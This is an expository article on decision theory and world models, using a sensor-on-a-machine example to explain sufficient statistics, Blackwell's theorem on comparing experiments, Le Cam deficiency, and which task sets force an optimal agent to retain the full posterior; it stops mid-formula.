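# How Much Task Diversity Forces an Optimal Agent to Keep a Full World Model

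## The question and the concepts it needs

A world model is information about the state of an agent's surroundings, how they will change, and how the agent's own actions would affect them. An agent here is anything that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a maintenance engineer or a trained neural network. Agents usually receive much more information than they need. Someone who only has to decide whether to carry an umbrella can forget nearly everything about the sky except the chance of rain, but they would need to remember more if they also had to fly a glider and bring in a harvest. The general question is which tasks an agent must be good at before it can no longer discard information about the world without doing worse at them.

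AI researchers have argued over a version of this question for decades. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can arise from loops of perception and action without any internal representation. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, take up that proposal and ask whether there is a shortcut to human-level AI that avoids learning a model. Statisticians know the problem in another form. De Heide (2026), in *Statistical reduction before the target is known*, asks what someone must keep when they have to reduce data before knowing how it will be used. An agent that may face many different tasks is in the same position whenever it decides what to remember.

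### A machine with a hidden fault

A factory machine, for example, may be sound, worn or cracked. Each of these is a state, meaning a description of the world complete enough to determine how well each action turns out. The agent cannot see the state. Its prior, the probabilities it assigns before seeing anything, is 0.5 for sound, 0.25 for worn and 0.25 for cracked. It then sees an observation, which here is one of four readings, x1 to x4, from a sensor on the machine.

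An experiment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation in each state. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, calls this a signal, and many economists call it an information structure. The first three columns of numbers below give the sensor's rule.

| Reading | If sound | If worn | If cracked | Overall probability | Posterior (sound, worn, cracked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
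| x1 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.30 | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) |
| x2 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.20 | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) |
| x3 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.25 | (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) |
| x4 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.25 | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) |

The last column holds the posteriors, the probabilities that an ideal reasoner gives to the states after each reading. To apply Bayes' rule for x3, we multiply each state's prior by the chance of x3 in that state, which gives 0.05 for sound, 0.15 for worn and 0.05 for cracked. These add to 0.25, the overall probability of x3, and dividing each by that total gives posteriors of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2.

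### Two tasks for the same machine

A task, or decision problem, is a set of available actions together with a payoff for each action in each state. In task A the agent runs the machine or stops it, and earns 1 for running a sound machine or stopping an unsound one, otherwise nothing. In task B it orders a spare part. A bearing earns 1 if the machine is worn, a casing earns 1 if it is cracked, and every other combination earns 0. The expected payoff of an action is its payoff in each state weighted by the posterior:

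| Reading | A: run | A: stop | B: bearing | B: casing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 or x2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| x3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| x4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

An agent that takes the best action after every reading averages 0.8 in task A and 0.35 in task B. Without the sensor, it would average 0.5 and 0.25, respectively. An agent's regret is how far its performance falls short of the best achievable, so an agent that ignores the sensor has a regret of 0.3 in task A and 0.1 in task B.

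In task A, the best action is to stop whether the reading is x3 or x4, so an agent that confuses them loses no reward. In task B, confusing them lowers its reward. An agent that knows only that the reading was x3 or x4 assigns probability 0.4 to worn and 0.4 to cracked, so it expects a reward of 0.4 from either part. Its overall average is 0.25, the same as it would get with no sensor.

A signal can thus be informative about the state and still be worthless for the task. In an exercise from Liang, an agent earns 1 for correctly guessing which of two equally likely states holds. Each signal is correct three times in four, so one signal gives an expected payoff of 3/4. A second, independent signal raises the agent's confidence to 0.9 if it agrees with the first and lowers it to 0.5 if it disagrees. The expected payoff is still 3/4, because neither outcome gives the agent a reason to change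 its guess.

### The readings that no task can tell apart

The readings x1 and x2, unlike x3 and x4, have identical posteriors. A reading affects an action's expected payoff only through the posterior, so any action in any task has the same expected payoff after x1 as after x2, and the agent can always merge the two readings.

The agent loses nothing by merging x1 and x2, even though x1 is more common. Suppose it remembers only that it saw one of the two. The chance that it was x1 is then 0.48/0.80 if the machine is sound and 0.12/0.20 if it is worn or cracked, which is 0.6 in every case. The difference between the readings is therefore noise, which the agent could reproduce by tossing a coin with a 0.6 chance of heads. Under De Heide's general condition, two observations can be merged when their rows in the experiment, which list their probabilities across the states, are proportional. Here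 each entry for x1 is 1.5 times the entry for x2. The condition does not depend on the prior, so an agent that started with different opinions about the machine could merge the same pair.

A statistic is any function of the observation, and a sufficient statistic is one that yields the same posterior as the observation itself. The idea goes back to R. A. Fisher's work in the 1920s. *Sufficient Statistics* gives the classical definition, that once the statistic is known, the remaining detail of the data has the same distribution whatever the truth is. The constant 0.6 above is an example. A sufficient statistic can still contain unnecessary detail, since the raw reading is itself sufficient. A minimal sufficient statistic keeps only what it must. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) treats as standard the definition that it can be computed from every other sufficient statistic.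 For the machine, the minimal sufficient statistic has three values, one for "x1 or x2", one for x3 and one for x4, and their labels don't matter.

The posterior is a minimal sufficient statistic. It is trivially sufficient, and every other sufficient summary determines it by definition, so no coarser summary is sufficient. (*Likelihood-Free Adaptive Bayesian Inference via Nonparametric Distribution Matching* (2025) has a proof that does not assume finitely many observations.) No set of tasks can therefore require an agent that sees one reading and acts once to retain more than the posterior. Blackwell's theorem concerns whether tasks can require it to retain that much.

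To garble an observation is to add noise to it or merge its values, without looking at the state. Merging x1 with x2 and merging x3 with x4 are both garblings, but only merging x1 with x2 is harmless in every task.

### Three things that go by the name of world model

In the example so far, the machine does not change and the agent acts only once. In most settings of interest, the agent acts repeatedly, using a history, which is the record of its observations and actions so far. A policy is a rule that takes the history, and the task if there are several, and returns an action or a probability for each action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) gives these standard definitions but notes that the meaning of "world model" remains surprisingly ambiguous. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) criticizes the use of one label for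 predictors of what happens next, compressed representations of what is there, and models of cause and effect, which are different commitments. For this question, we need to distinguish three objects.

**The posterior over the present state** is (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) after x3. Control theorists call it the belief state when it is conditioned on a history. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) uses a similar concept. It defines a network as having a world model if a simple function, such as a linear one, can compute a meaningful feature of the world's current state from the network's internal activity. The definition deliberately leaves out the effects of actions. A network could meet it by encoding the most likely state without that state's probability, so it requires less than a full posterior.

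**The transition function** gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action taken. Suppose that a day of running cracks a worn machine with probability 0.1 and changes nothing else. This probability describes how machines of this kind behave, and no reading from today's machine contains it. The agent still needs it to update its posterior. After x3, a day of running changes the posterior from (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.54, 0.26), which Bayes' rule then corrects with the next reading. An agent can know the transition function perfectly without knowing what state its own machine is in. Richens and colleagues use "world model" to mean an approximation to the transition function with a known limit on the error, and they explicitly distinguish this from representations of the state alone.

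**The causal structure** specifies which variables influence which, and hence what would happen if someone intervened to change one of them. An agent that sees x4 gives probability 0.6 to a crack. If someone jams the sensor so that it always shows x4, the probability is still 0.25, because cracks affect readings and not the reverse. The table of probabilities would be the same if the reading caused the fault, but then jamming the sensor would raise the probability to 0.6. The table therefore does not contain the causal structure. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, represent this third object as a causal Bayesian network, a diagram of arrows from causes to effects with a probability for each variable given its direct causes. This is enough to calculate the result of any intervention.

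The transition function describes the consequences of the agent's own actions from one moment to the next, which makes it distinct from the causal structure. Nayebi (2026) observes in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that the transition function does not in general determine the causal relations between components of the state at the same moment, such as the heat of a bearing and its wear. Kori and Russo point out that if the agent learned the transition function by watching others, its predictions describe the effects of actions only if no unmeasured factor influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. For example, if operators tend to stop machines that already sound bad, stopping will look harmful.

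### Two senses of keeping a model

There is a further ambiguity in the claim that an agent "keeps" or "contains" any of these things.

The claim may concern the agent's memory. Nayebi treats memory as a function of the history and requires the policy to depend on the history only through memory. Two histories are aliased if they leave the memory in the same state. In this sense, an agent retains the posterior over the machine if it does not alias readings whose posteriors differ. The agent need not store the number 0.6, since three arbitrary but distinct marks in a logbook would be enough.

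The claim may instead concern what an observer could work out from the agent's behaviour. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, describes approximately reconstructing the environment by querying the agent as a black box. The observer sets tasks and draws inferences from the agent's choices. Suppose that running a sound machine earns 1, running an unsound one earns nothing, and stopping earns a fixed c. An optimal agent that has seen x1 runs the machine when c is below 0.8 and stops it when c is above 0.8. An observer who varies c to find where the agent switches can recover the posterior probability of "sound" without examining the agent's internals.

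For readings, the implication between the two senses runs only one way. If an agent acts differently after x3 and after x4, its memory must distinguish them, because a reading can affect the action only through memory. But an agent that records every reading and faces only task A would never show in its behaviour that it can tell a worn machine from a cracked one. The two senses are even less closely linked for the transition function. Because it does not vary with the day's readings, it can be implicit in how the agent's policy responds to different goals, even when the agent has no memory of its history.

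An observer's reconstruction is also limited. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, stress that many different models can generate the same outcomes from the same actions, and that no agent, however capable, could distinguish between them. An observer studying an agent's behaviour can therefore, at most, tell apart worlds that differ in the agent's inputs and outputs. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, give the observer a larger role. They treat a model as an interpretation that the observer imposes by assigning beliefs to the agent's internal states, so that the beliefs change consistently as new inputs arrive. They accept that this model may be trivial, so having one is a much weaker property than having a model that somebody could extract and use for prediction.

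### "Can use" and "must have"

In control theory, an agent can act optimally under uncertainty by computing its belief state and then taking the best action given that state. Nayebi argues that this doesn't establish that optimal agents must have belief states, because the classical results are constructive. They show that one design works, but not whether other designs could work equally well without a belief state.

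In task A, an agent can perform optimally without keeping the full posterior. An agent that computes the posterior and then picks the better action averages 0.8. An agent with the rule "run on x1 or x2, otherwise stop" also averages 0.8, but it stores only one bit, which does not distinguish worn from cracked. Perfect performance on task A is therefore no evidence that an agent retains the posterior. An agent may not need an explicit model of the transition function either. Model-free reinforcement learning trains a policy directly from rewards, and Zhu notes that an explicit model of the dynamics can help with this but is not always necessary. Richens and Everitt therefore treat sufficiency and necessity as separate claims that need separate proofs. Sufficiency means that someone with a good model can derive good policies from it, and necessity means that good policies already determine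 a good model. The slogan that every good regulator must be a model of its system is a claim of necessity, though Virgo and colleagues deny that the original theorem establishes it.

The usual counterexample to the claim that an optimal agent needs a world model is a lookup table. Li and colleagues remark that a program could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe from a stored list of move sequences, and that it seems unhelpful to credit such a program with a model of the game. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* offers the partial reply that a table with very many entries takes a longer program than computing the answers does, so a limit on program length would exclude it. Requiring optimal performance alone would not. But the counterexample is less damaging if the claim is about information rather than mechanism. A table that gives the right order in task B must have different entries for x3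 and x4, so it does not alias them even though it does no reasoning.

To show that an agent must have some piece of information, one has to show that every agent without it, whatever its design, scores below what is achievable on at least one of the tasks. Describing a successful agent that uses the information is not enough. On Task B, any agent that merges x3 and x4 averages at most 0.25 when 0.35 is achievable, so an optimal agent must distinguish them. Such arguments establish only the minimum an agent must represent. *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (2026) makes explicit that a representation can carry unused information with no loss of predictive performance. For example, an agent that remembers x1 and x2 separately, along with the time of day and the colour of the paint, scores exactly as well as one that has forgotten all of it.

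## What good performance on every task requires: Blackwell's theorem

Whether an agent needs to keep the whole posterior depends on its tasks. The easiest case to settle is the most demanding one, where a single memory has to serve every possible task. The answer comes from the statistician David Blackwell's work on when one experiment is at least as good as another for every purpose.

His question also applies to memory, because a summary of an observation is itself an experiment. Suppose an engineer replaces the sensor's display with a fault light that comes on for x3 and x4 and stays off for x1 and x2. The light comes on with probability 0.2 if the machine is sound and 0.8 if it is worn or cracked. An agent that has merged x3 with x4 (and x1 with x2) in its memory has the same information as an agent that sees only the light. To find out what the agent loses by merging them, we can compare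 the light with the full sensor.

### The theorem

Let P and Q be two experiments about the same states, where P(x | s) is the probability that P produces outcome x in state s, and similarly for Q(y | s). Q is a garbling of P if there is a noise rule M, giving the probability M(y | x) of reporting y after seeing x, such that for every outcome y and state s

Q(y | s) = Σₓ M(y | x) P(x | s).

The state does not appear in M, because whoever adds the noise sees only x. For finitely many states and outcomes, the following three conditions are equivalent:

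1. Q is a garbling of P.
2. In every task, an agent that observes P can achieve at least as high an expected payoff as an agent that observes Q.
3. For every continuous convex function of the posterior, the function's average value under P is at least its average value under Q.

Expected payoffs depend on a prior, but any one prior that gives every state a positive probability will do, which Liang sets as an exercise. Multiplying a state's prior probability by some factor has the same effect on expected payoffs as multiplying all the payoffs in that state by it. Condition 2 covers every payoff table, so it already covers every change of prior. The comparison can also be made without a prior, by requiring that for each way of acting on Q there is a way of acting on P that does at least as well in every state. Buscemi (2010), in *Comparison of quantum statistical models*, proves that this comparison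 always agrees with the one that uses a uniform prior.

The idea of comparing experiments across all tasks came from unpublished work by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved that a garbling is never better than the original. He proved the converse only for two states and wrote that the general case was open. Sherman and Stein proved it that same year for experiments with finitely many outcomes. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof without that restriction, so the result is often called the Blackwell-Sherman-Stein theorem.

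### A garbling is never better

Suppose that Q is a garbling of P through the noise rule M. An agent that observes P can then copy any rule for acting on Q's outcomes. After seeing x, the agent draws a simulated outcome y with probability M(y | x) and takes the action the rule assigns to y.

In state s, the pretend outcome is y with probability Σₓ M(y | x) P(x | s), which equals Q(y | s) by the definition of a garbling. In every state, the copying agent therefore takes each action with the same probability as the original agent and earns the same expected payoff, whatever the payoffs are. It can copy every rule available to an agent that observes Q, including the best one, so its own best rule must be at least as good.

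### An experiment that is never better is a garbling

To prove the converse, which is harder, we suppose that Q is not a garbling of P and construct a task in which an agent that observes Q does strictly better than one that observes P. The proof in Liang's notes, which follows one by de Oliveira, has four steps.

1. Write each experiment that has Q's outcomes as a table, with a row for each state and a column for each outcome. The garblings of P form a set of such tables. This set is convex, meaning that it contains every average of its members, because choosing at random between two noise rules gives another noise rule. It is also closed and bounded.
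2. Q lies outside this set. By the separating hyperplane theorem, a flat boundary can be drawn between a closed, bounded convex set and any point outside it. So there are weights v(y, s), one for each cell of the table, such that the weighted sum of the cells is strictly greater for Q than for any garbling of P.
3. Turn the weights into a task. The actions are announcements of Q's outcomes, and announcing y in state s pays v(y, s) divided by the prior probability of s. The division cancels the prior, so an agent's expected payoff is the weighted sum for the table of its announcements.
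4. An agent that observes Q can announce what it sees, and so earn the weighted sum for Q. An agent that observes P has to choose its announcement on the basis of x, perhaps at random. Any way of doing this is a noise rule, so it earns the weighted sum for some garbling of P, which is strictly less.

Let P be the fault light and Q the full sensor. Announcing x3 when the machine is worn and announcing x4 when it is cracked each get a weight of 1, and everything else gets 0. The sensor's weighted sum is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. The light behaves the same way for worn and cracked machines, so any garbling of it has the same row for both. The garbling's weighted sum is the probability of x3 plus the probability of x4 in that row, which is at most 1. If "announce x3" means ordering a bearing and "announce x4" means ordering a casing, this is task B, apart from a change of scale and two extra actions that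 never help.

The third step needs the assumption to hold for every task. The weights depend on where Q lies relative to the garblings of P, so the assumption has to cover whatever payoff table they produce. Assuming only that the light is as good as the sensor in task A would not be enough, because that is true even though the sensor is not a garbling of the light.

The two conditions also differ in the order of their quantifiers. Condition 2 lets an agent that observes P use a different rule for each task, whereas condition 1 supplies one noise rule that works for all tasks. *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* (Börgers, 2023) uses a two-player game to get from condition 2 to condition 1. One player picks a table of losses for Q's outcomes in each state, and the opponent picks a noise rule to apply to P. If P is never worse than Q, then for any given table the opponent has a noise rule that does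 no worse than Q. Because the game has an equilibrium, the opponent also has a single noise rule that does no worse than Q against every table, and that rule must reproduce Q exactly.

### The same result in terms of posteriors

After any observation, the best payoff an agent can expect, V(q), depends only on its posterior q. Each action's expected payoff is the average of its payoffs across the states, weighted by q, and V(q) is the largest of these averages. Each average is a linear function of q, and the maximum of several linear functions is convex, so V is convex. In task A, V(q) is the probability of "sound" or one minus that probability, whichever is greater. In task B, it is the greater of the probabilities of "worn" and "cracked".

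Garbling averages posteriors. When the fault light is on, the posterior is (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), which is halfway between the posteriors after x3 and x4. Because V is convex, its value at an average of two posteriors is never higher than the average of its values at those posteriors, so merging the readings can't raise the agent's payoff. The size of any loss depends on the shape of V between the two posteriors. In task A, V is 0.8 at both posteriors and at their average, so the agent loses nothing. In task B, V is 0.6 at both posteriors but 0.4 at their average. The agent loses 0.2 whenever the reading is x3 or x4, which is half the time, so its average loss is 0.10.

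This explains why condition 1 implies condition 3. Condition 3 implies condition 2 because V is convex in every task. To show that condition 2 implies condition 3, Blackwell used the fact that the maximum of finitely many linear functions can approximate any continuous convex function as closely as we like. Each such maximum is the V of some task.

The theorem can also show that a signal is valuable even when it doesn't help in a given task. In Liang's example of guessing between two equally likely states, a second signal added nothing. But two signals that agree give a confidence of 0.9, which no garbling of a single signal could produce, so the second signal must help in some task. One such task adds a safe action that scores 0.8 in both states. With one signal, the agent always takes the safe action and scores 0.8. With two, it guesses when they agree, which happens five times in eight,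 and otherwise takes the safe action, averaging 0.8625.

### What a memory must keep to serve every task

Any summary of an observation is a garbling of it, so an agent with only the summary can never do better than one with the observation itself. For the summary to lose nothing in any task, the observation must also be a garbling of the summary, which means that someone with only the summary must be able to generate observations with the right probabilities in every state. *On Experiments* (van Rooyen, 2025) defines sufficiency by this condition.

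A summary loses nothing in any task exactly when it is sufficient, meaning that it always yields the same posterior as the observation. If the posteriors are the same, the summary supports the same payoffs in every task. Conversely, suppose a summary loses nothing in any task. By condition 3, the observation and the summary must give the same average for every continuous convex function of the posterior. One such function is the sum of the squared probabilities. It is strictly convex, so its value at the average of two different posteriors is lower than the average of its values at each. The posterior after a value of the summary is an average of the posteriors after the readings that produce it. If any of those readings had different posteriors, the summary would have a strictly lower average sum of squares than the observation. The readings must all have the same posterior, so the summary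 is sufficient.

For x3 and x4, the sum of squares is 0.44 after either reading and 0.36 after the merged one, so merging them must reduce performance in some task. Merging x1 with x2 leaves the sum unchanged. An agent that must act optimally in every task, with a memory fixed before it learns which task it faces, can forget only the difference between x1 and x2, so it has to keep the whole posterior.

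### Summaries that cannot be ranked

The theorem gives only a partial order of experiments, since each of two experiments may be better than the other in some task. For example, a crack alarm rings for x4 and stays silent for x1, x2 and x3. It rings with probability 0.1 if the machine is sound, 0.2 if it is worn and 0.6 if it is cracked.

In task A, the agent runs the machine when the alarm is silent and stops it when the alarm rings, and it is right with probability 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.65. In task B, it orders a bearing when the alarm is silent and a casing when the alarm rings, and it is right with probability 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35.

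| What the agent sees | Payoff in task A | Payoff in task B | Mutual information with the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sensor | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.35 bits |
| Fault light | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.28 bits |
| Crack alarm | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.15 bits |

The fault light is better in task A and the crack alarm is better in task B, so neither can be a garbling of the other. We can also check this directly. The light comes on equally often for worn and cracked machines, so adding noise to it could not reproduce an alarm that rings at different rates for them. Now suppose we try to reproduce the light from the alarm, turning on a light with probability a when the alarm rings and b when it is silent. To match the fault light's rates for sound and worn machines, we would need 0.1a + 0.9b = 0.2 and 0.2a + 0.8b = 0.8. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives a − b = 6, which is impossible for probabilities.

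The last column of the table gives the mutual information, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about the state, measured by entropy. It ranks every pair of experiments, and it ranks the fault light well above the crack alarm, even though the alarm is better in task B. Van Rooyen shows that mutual information is the value of an experiment in one particular task, in which the agent reports a probability for each state and receives a logarithmic penalty. A memory with more bits of information about the world is therefore better for that task, but may be worse for others.

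An agent that chooses between the light and the alarm once it knows its task would earn 0.80 in task A and 0.35 in task B, as much as with the full sensor. For this kind of choice, *Complementary Information Sources* (Wang, 2026) proves that a set of sources matches a rival source in every task only if the rival is a garbling of some fixed lottery over the set. The lottery's weights can't depend on the task, and the agent learns which source it got.

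No lottery over the light and the alarm meets this condition. In one task, the agent both decides whether to run the machine and orders a part, and it earns the average of the payoffs from A and B. It earns 0.575 with the full sensor, 0.525 with the light and 0.50 with the alarm. Switching summaries between tasks doesn't help when a single task requires both distinctions.

The order is also fragile. Blackwell gave an example with three states and a test that comes up positive with probability 0, 1/2 and 1 in those states. A second test with probabilities 0.49, 0.50 and 0.52 is nearly worthless, but it isn't a garbling of the first, because any garbling must have a middle probability exactly halfway between the other two. The second test is therefore better for some task, though only very slightly. Renou and Venel (2023), in *Comparing Experiments in Discounted Problems*, cite another example,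 due to Lehmann, in which a measurement with an error spread evenly over plus or minus 1/3 is not always better than one with an error spread evenly over plus or minus 1/2.

### How much an imperfect summary can cost

An exact order like this is of limited use for agents that are only nearly optimal. In 1964, Lucien Le Cam provided the approximate version, which measures how closely one experiment can simulate another.

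The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outcomes. For finitely many outcomes, it is half the sum of the absolute differences. The deficiency of P relative to Q is

δ(P, Q) = min over M of max over s of TV( Σₓ M(· | x) P(x | s), Q(· | s) ).

To compute the deficiency, we apply a noise rule M to P, find the state in which the result is furthest from Q, and choose the M that minimizes that distance. The deficiency is zero exactly when Q is a garbling of P. For Blackwell's two tests, it is only 0.0025.

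The deficiency δ(P, Q) limits how much expected payoff an agent can lose by observing P instead of Q. The agent can use the best noise rule to turn an outcome of P into a simulated outcome of Q and act on that, as in the proof that a garbling is never better. In each state, its action probabilities then differ from those of an agent that observes Q by at most δ in total variation, so if all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, its expected payoff is at most δ lower. Le Cam's theorem, as presented in *Le cam theory on the comparison of statistical models* (2016), adds the converse, that if an agent that observes P can match any agent that observes Q to within ε, on every such task and in every state, then the deficiency is at most ε. Wang states the result as an equation, with δ(P, Q) equal to the largest payoff advantage of Q over P across all priors and tasks with payoffs between 0 and 1.

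We can work this out for the fault light and the full sensor. When the light is off, the imitator reports x1 with probability 0.6 and x2 with probability 0.4. When it is on, the imitator tosses a fair coin between x3 and x4. This gives the following probabilities of each report:

| State | Sensor: x1 or x2, x3, x4 | Imitation: x1 or x2, x3, x4 | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0 |
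| Worn | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Cracked | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.2 |

The deficiency is therefore at most 0.2. It can't be less, because any imitation based on the light has the same distribution for worn and cracked machines. The sensor's distributions in those two states are 0.4 apart, so no single distribution can be closer than 0.2 to both. Merging x3 with x4 thus has a deficiency of exactly 0.2, and costs at most 0.2 in any task with payoffs between 0 and 1. (The crack alarm's deficiency relative to the sensor is higher, at about 0.27.)

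In task B, merging lowers the expected payoff by only 0.10, rather than the full 0.2, because of the prior. Le Cam's deficiency uses the worst state, but half of the machines are sound, and for those the imitation is perfect. Van Rooyen defines a version for a fixed prior that averages the distances over the states. Here the average is 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.10, so no task with payoffs between 0 and 1 can have a larger loss than task B under this prior. A loss of 0.2 requires a different prior. If every machine were either worn or cracked, with equal probability, an agent in task B would earn 0.7 with the sensor and 0.5 with the light. Van Rooyen also shows that, for a fixed prior and finitely many outcomes, linear programming can find the best noise rule, so the calculation is routine for larger examples.

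The effect of merging depends on the range of the payoffs. If task B gave the agent −1 instead of 0 for a part that didn't match the fault, the payoffs would span 2 and merging would lower the expected payoff by 0.20 under the original prior. Van Rooyen scales the bound by the largest absolute loss, which is correct for losses between 0 and 1 but makes the bound too low by a factor of two in a case like this one.

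The converse is the useful part for near-optimal agents. Suppose an agent's regret, measured as a difference, is at most 0.05 in every task with payoffs between 0 and 1 and under every prior. Then someone must be able to regenerate the sensor's readings from the agent's memory to within 0.05 in every state. The memory therefore can't merge x3 with x4, but it doesn't have to be a perfect record. A memory that swaps x3 and x4 by mistake one time in eight has a deficiency of exactly 0.05, so it still meets the limit.

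### What the theorem leaves open

Blackwell's theorem ranks sources of information by what an ideal user could do with them, but an actual agent may do worse with a better source. For example, an engineer who swaps the meanings of x3 and x4 earns 0.15 in task B with the full sensor, but would earn 0.25 with the fault light. Drawing on a result by Whitmeyer, *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) makes the more general point that, within the class of belief-updating rules it considers, every rule other than Bayes' rule has some task in which a more informative experiment leads to a lower payoff. So optimal performance in every task implies that an agent has the posterior, but having the posterior doesn't guarantee good performance.

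The theorem also concerns a single observation and a single action. When an agent acts repeatedly, the timing of information matters as well as the amount. Renou and Venel compare a source that reveals nothing on the first day and everything on the second with one that gives a signal on the first day that is correct 7 times in 12 and nothing on the second. If the agent faces the same task on both days and weights them equally, the late but perfect source is better for every task. Renou and Venel show that the comparison reduces to Blackwell's if we treat the day as part of the outcome and its weight as a probability. Their result assumes that the agent remembers all its past signals; what its memory must hold over time is a separate question.

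Finally, the condition covers every task, but no agent is trained or tested on all of them. In 1953 Blackwell restricted the comparison to tasks with a fixed number k of available actions. This comparison is weaker in general, but equivalent to the full one when there are only two states. For the machine, far fewer tasks are enough, since an agent that is optimal in both A and B must already distinguish x3, x4 and the merged x1 and x2 from one another.

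## Working out what a given set of tasks requires

Tasks A and B together force an agent to keep the full posterior because A separates sound machines from unsound ones and B separates worn machines from cracked ones. The same reasoning works for any list of tasks and any experiment with finitely many outcomes:

1. List the posteriors that can occur. Observations with the same posterior count as one.
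2. For each task, find the best action at each posterior, and group the posteriors that have the same best action.
3. Overlay these divisions, keeping two posteriors together only if every task puts them together.
4. Compare the result with the division that gives every posterior a group of its own.

An optimal agent has to keep the whole posterior if the two divisions match. Otherwise, it can forget the differences between posteriors in the same group.

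The procedure works because the agent has to choose its action from what it remembers. If one action is best at every posterior in a group, the agent can take that action without knowing which posterior it has. Otherwise, any action it takes is suboptimal at one or more posteriors in the group, and each of them sometimes occurs.

| Tasks | Groups of readings | Probabilities of the groups | Bits |
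|---|---|---|---|
| A | x1, x2 / x3, x4 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |
| B | x1, x2, x3 / x4, or x3 / x1, x2, x4 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.81 |
| A and B | x1, x2 / x3 / x4 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Raw reading | x1 / x2 / x3 / x4 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.985 |

The last column is the entropy of the groups, −Σ p log₂ p, which measures how much memory they take up on average. Tasks A and B together require 1.5 bits, the entropy of the full posterior division. The remaining 0.485 bits of the raw reading only distinguish x1 from x2.

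*Task-Aware Identifiability* (Jiao, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard term "refines" for this relation. One division refines another if each of its groups lies inside a group of the other, so a memory serves a task without loss if its division refines the task's. The paper's own theorem is about states instead of posteriors. If two states give every observation the same probability, no procedure that relies on the observations can tell them apart, and repeating the observation doesn't help. For example, the fault light comes on with probability 0.8 for both worn and cracked machines, so an engineer who checks it a thousand times still won't know which fault the machine has.

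We can also use the groups to calculate how much an agent loses if its memory is too coarse. For each group in its memory, we compare the average payoff of the best single action with that of choosing the best action at each posterior separately. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (Li and Shen, 2026) applies this calculation to a controller that decides whether a language model should ask for clarification, refuse or assist. The controller sees the governing policy and two on/off features from inside the small model SmolLM2. Two requests in the paper's data gave the controller identical inputs, although one deserved help and the other asked for fabricated documents. Choosing separately for each would give an average loss of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the best shared response, refusing both, has a loss of 0.3125. Across 96 situations,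 the best possible rule for such a controller lost 0.108 or 0.117 more than one with full information, depending on which of two feature sets it used. Better training could not remove this extra loss, because the controller's input lacked the necessary information.

### What to do about ties

In task B, a bearing and a casing both have an expected payoff of 0.1 after x1 or x2, so an optimal agent can order either. It can therefore group x1 and x2 with x3 and order a bearing after all three, or group them with x4 and order a casing. Each grouping takes 0.81 bits, so task B has two smallest summaries. To act optimally in this task, the agent only has to distinguish x3 from x4.

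A task separates two posteriors if they have no best action in common in that task. A set of tasks is separating if, for any two different posteriors that can occur, at least one task separates them. An optimal agent must keep the whole posterior exactly when its set of tasks is separating. Merging two posteriors lowers the payoff in any task that separates them, but if no task separates them, they share a best action in every task and the agent can merge them without losing any payoff. We can therefore decide whether a set of tasks forces the agent to keep the whole posterior by checking only pairs of posteriors.

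When the set isn't separating, comparing situations in pairs is not always enough to find the smallest summary. Li and Shen give an example with three situations. Asking and assisting are tied for best in the first, asking and refusing in the second, and assisting and refusing in the third. Any two situations share a best response, but no response is best in all three. An agent that can't tell the situations apart does best by choosing among the three responses at random, which gives it a one in three chance of being wrong in each situation.

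Li and Shen prove that with m actions, any such conflicting group contains a conflicting subgroup of at most m situations. For an exactly optimal agent, a group conflicts when no action is best throughout it. We can then pick, for each action, one situation in the group where it isn't best, and the situations we picked already conflict. So if every task has two actions, checking pairs is enough. Otherwise, finding the fewest labels an agent needs is a colouring problem in which no conflicting group may have all its members in one colour.

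### How many two-action tasks it takes

Suppose a task has two actions, a and b, with payoffs u(a, s) and u(b, s) in state s. At posterior q, the agent prefers a when

Σₛ q(s) [u(a, s) − u(b, s)] > 0.

The left side is linear in q, so the boundary between the two preferences is flat. Posteriors over n states fill a space of d = n − 1 dimensions, because the probabilities must add to 1. For the machine, this space is a triangle, and each two-action task cuts it along a straight line. Task A's line contains the posteriors where "sound" has probability 0.5, and task B's contains those where "worn" and "cracked" are equally likely. The posterior after x1 or x2 lies on task B's line, so task B's two actions tie there.

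K cuts in d dimensions make at most

C(K, 0) + C(K, 1) + … + C(K, d)

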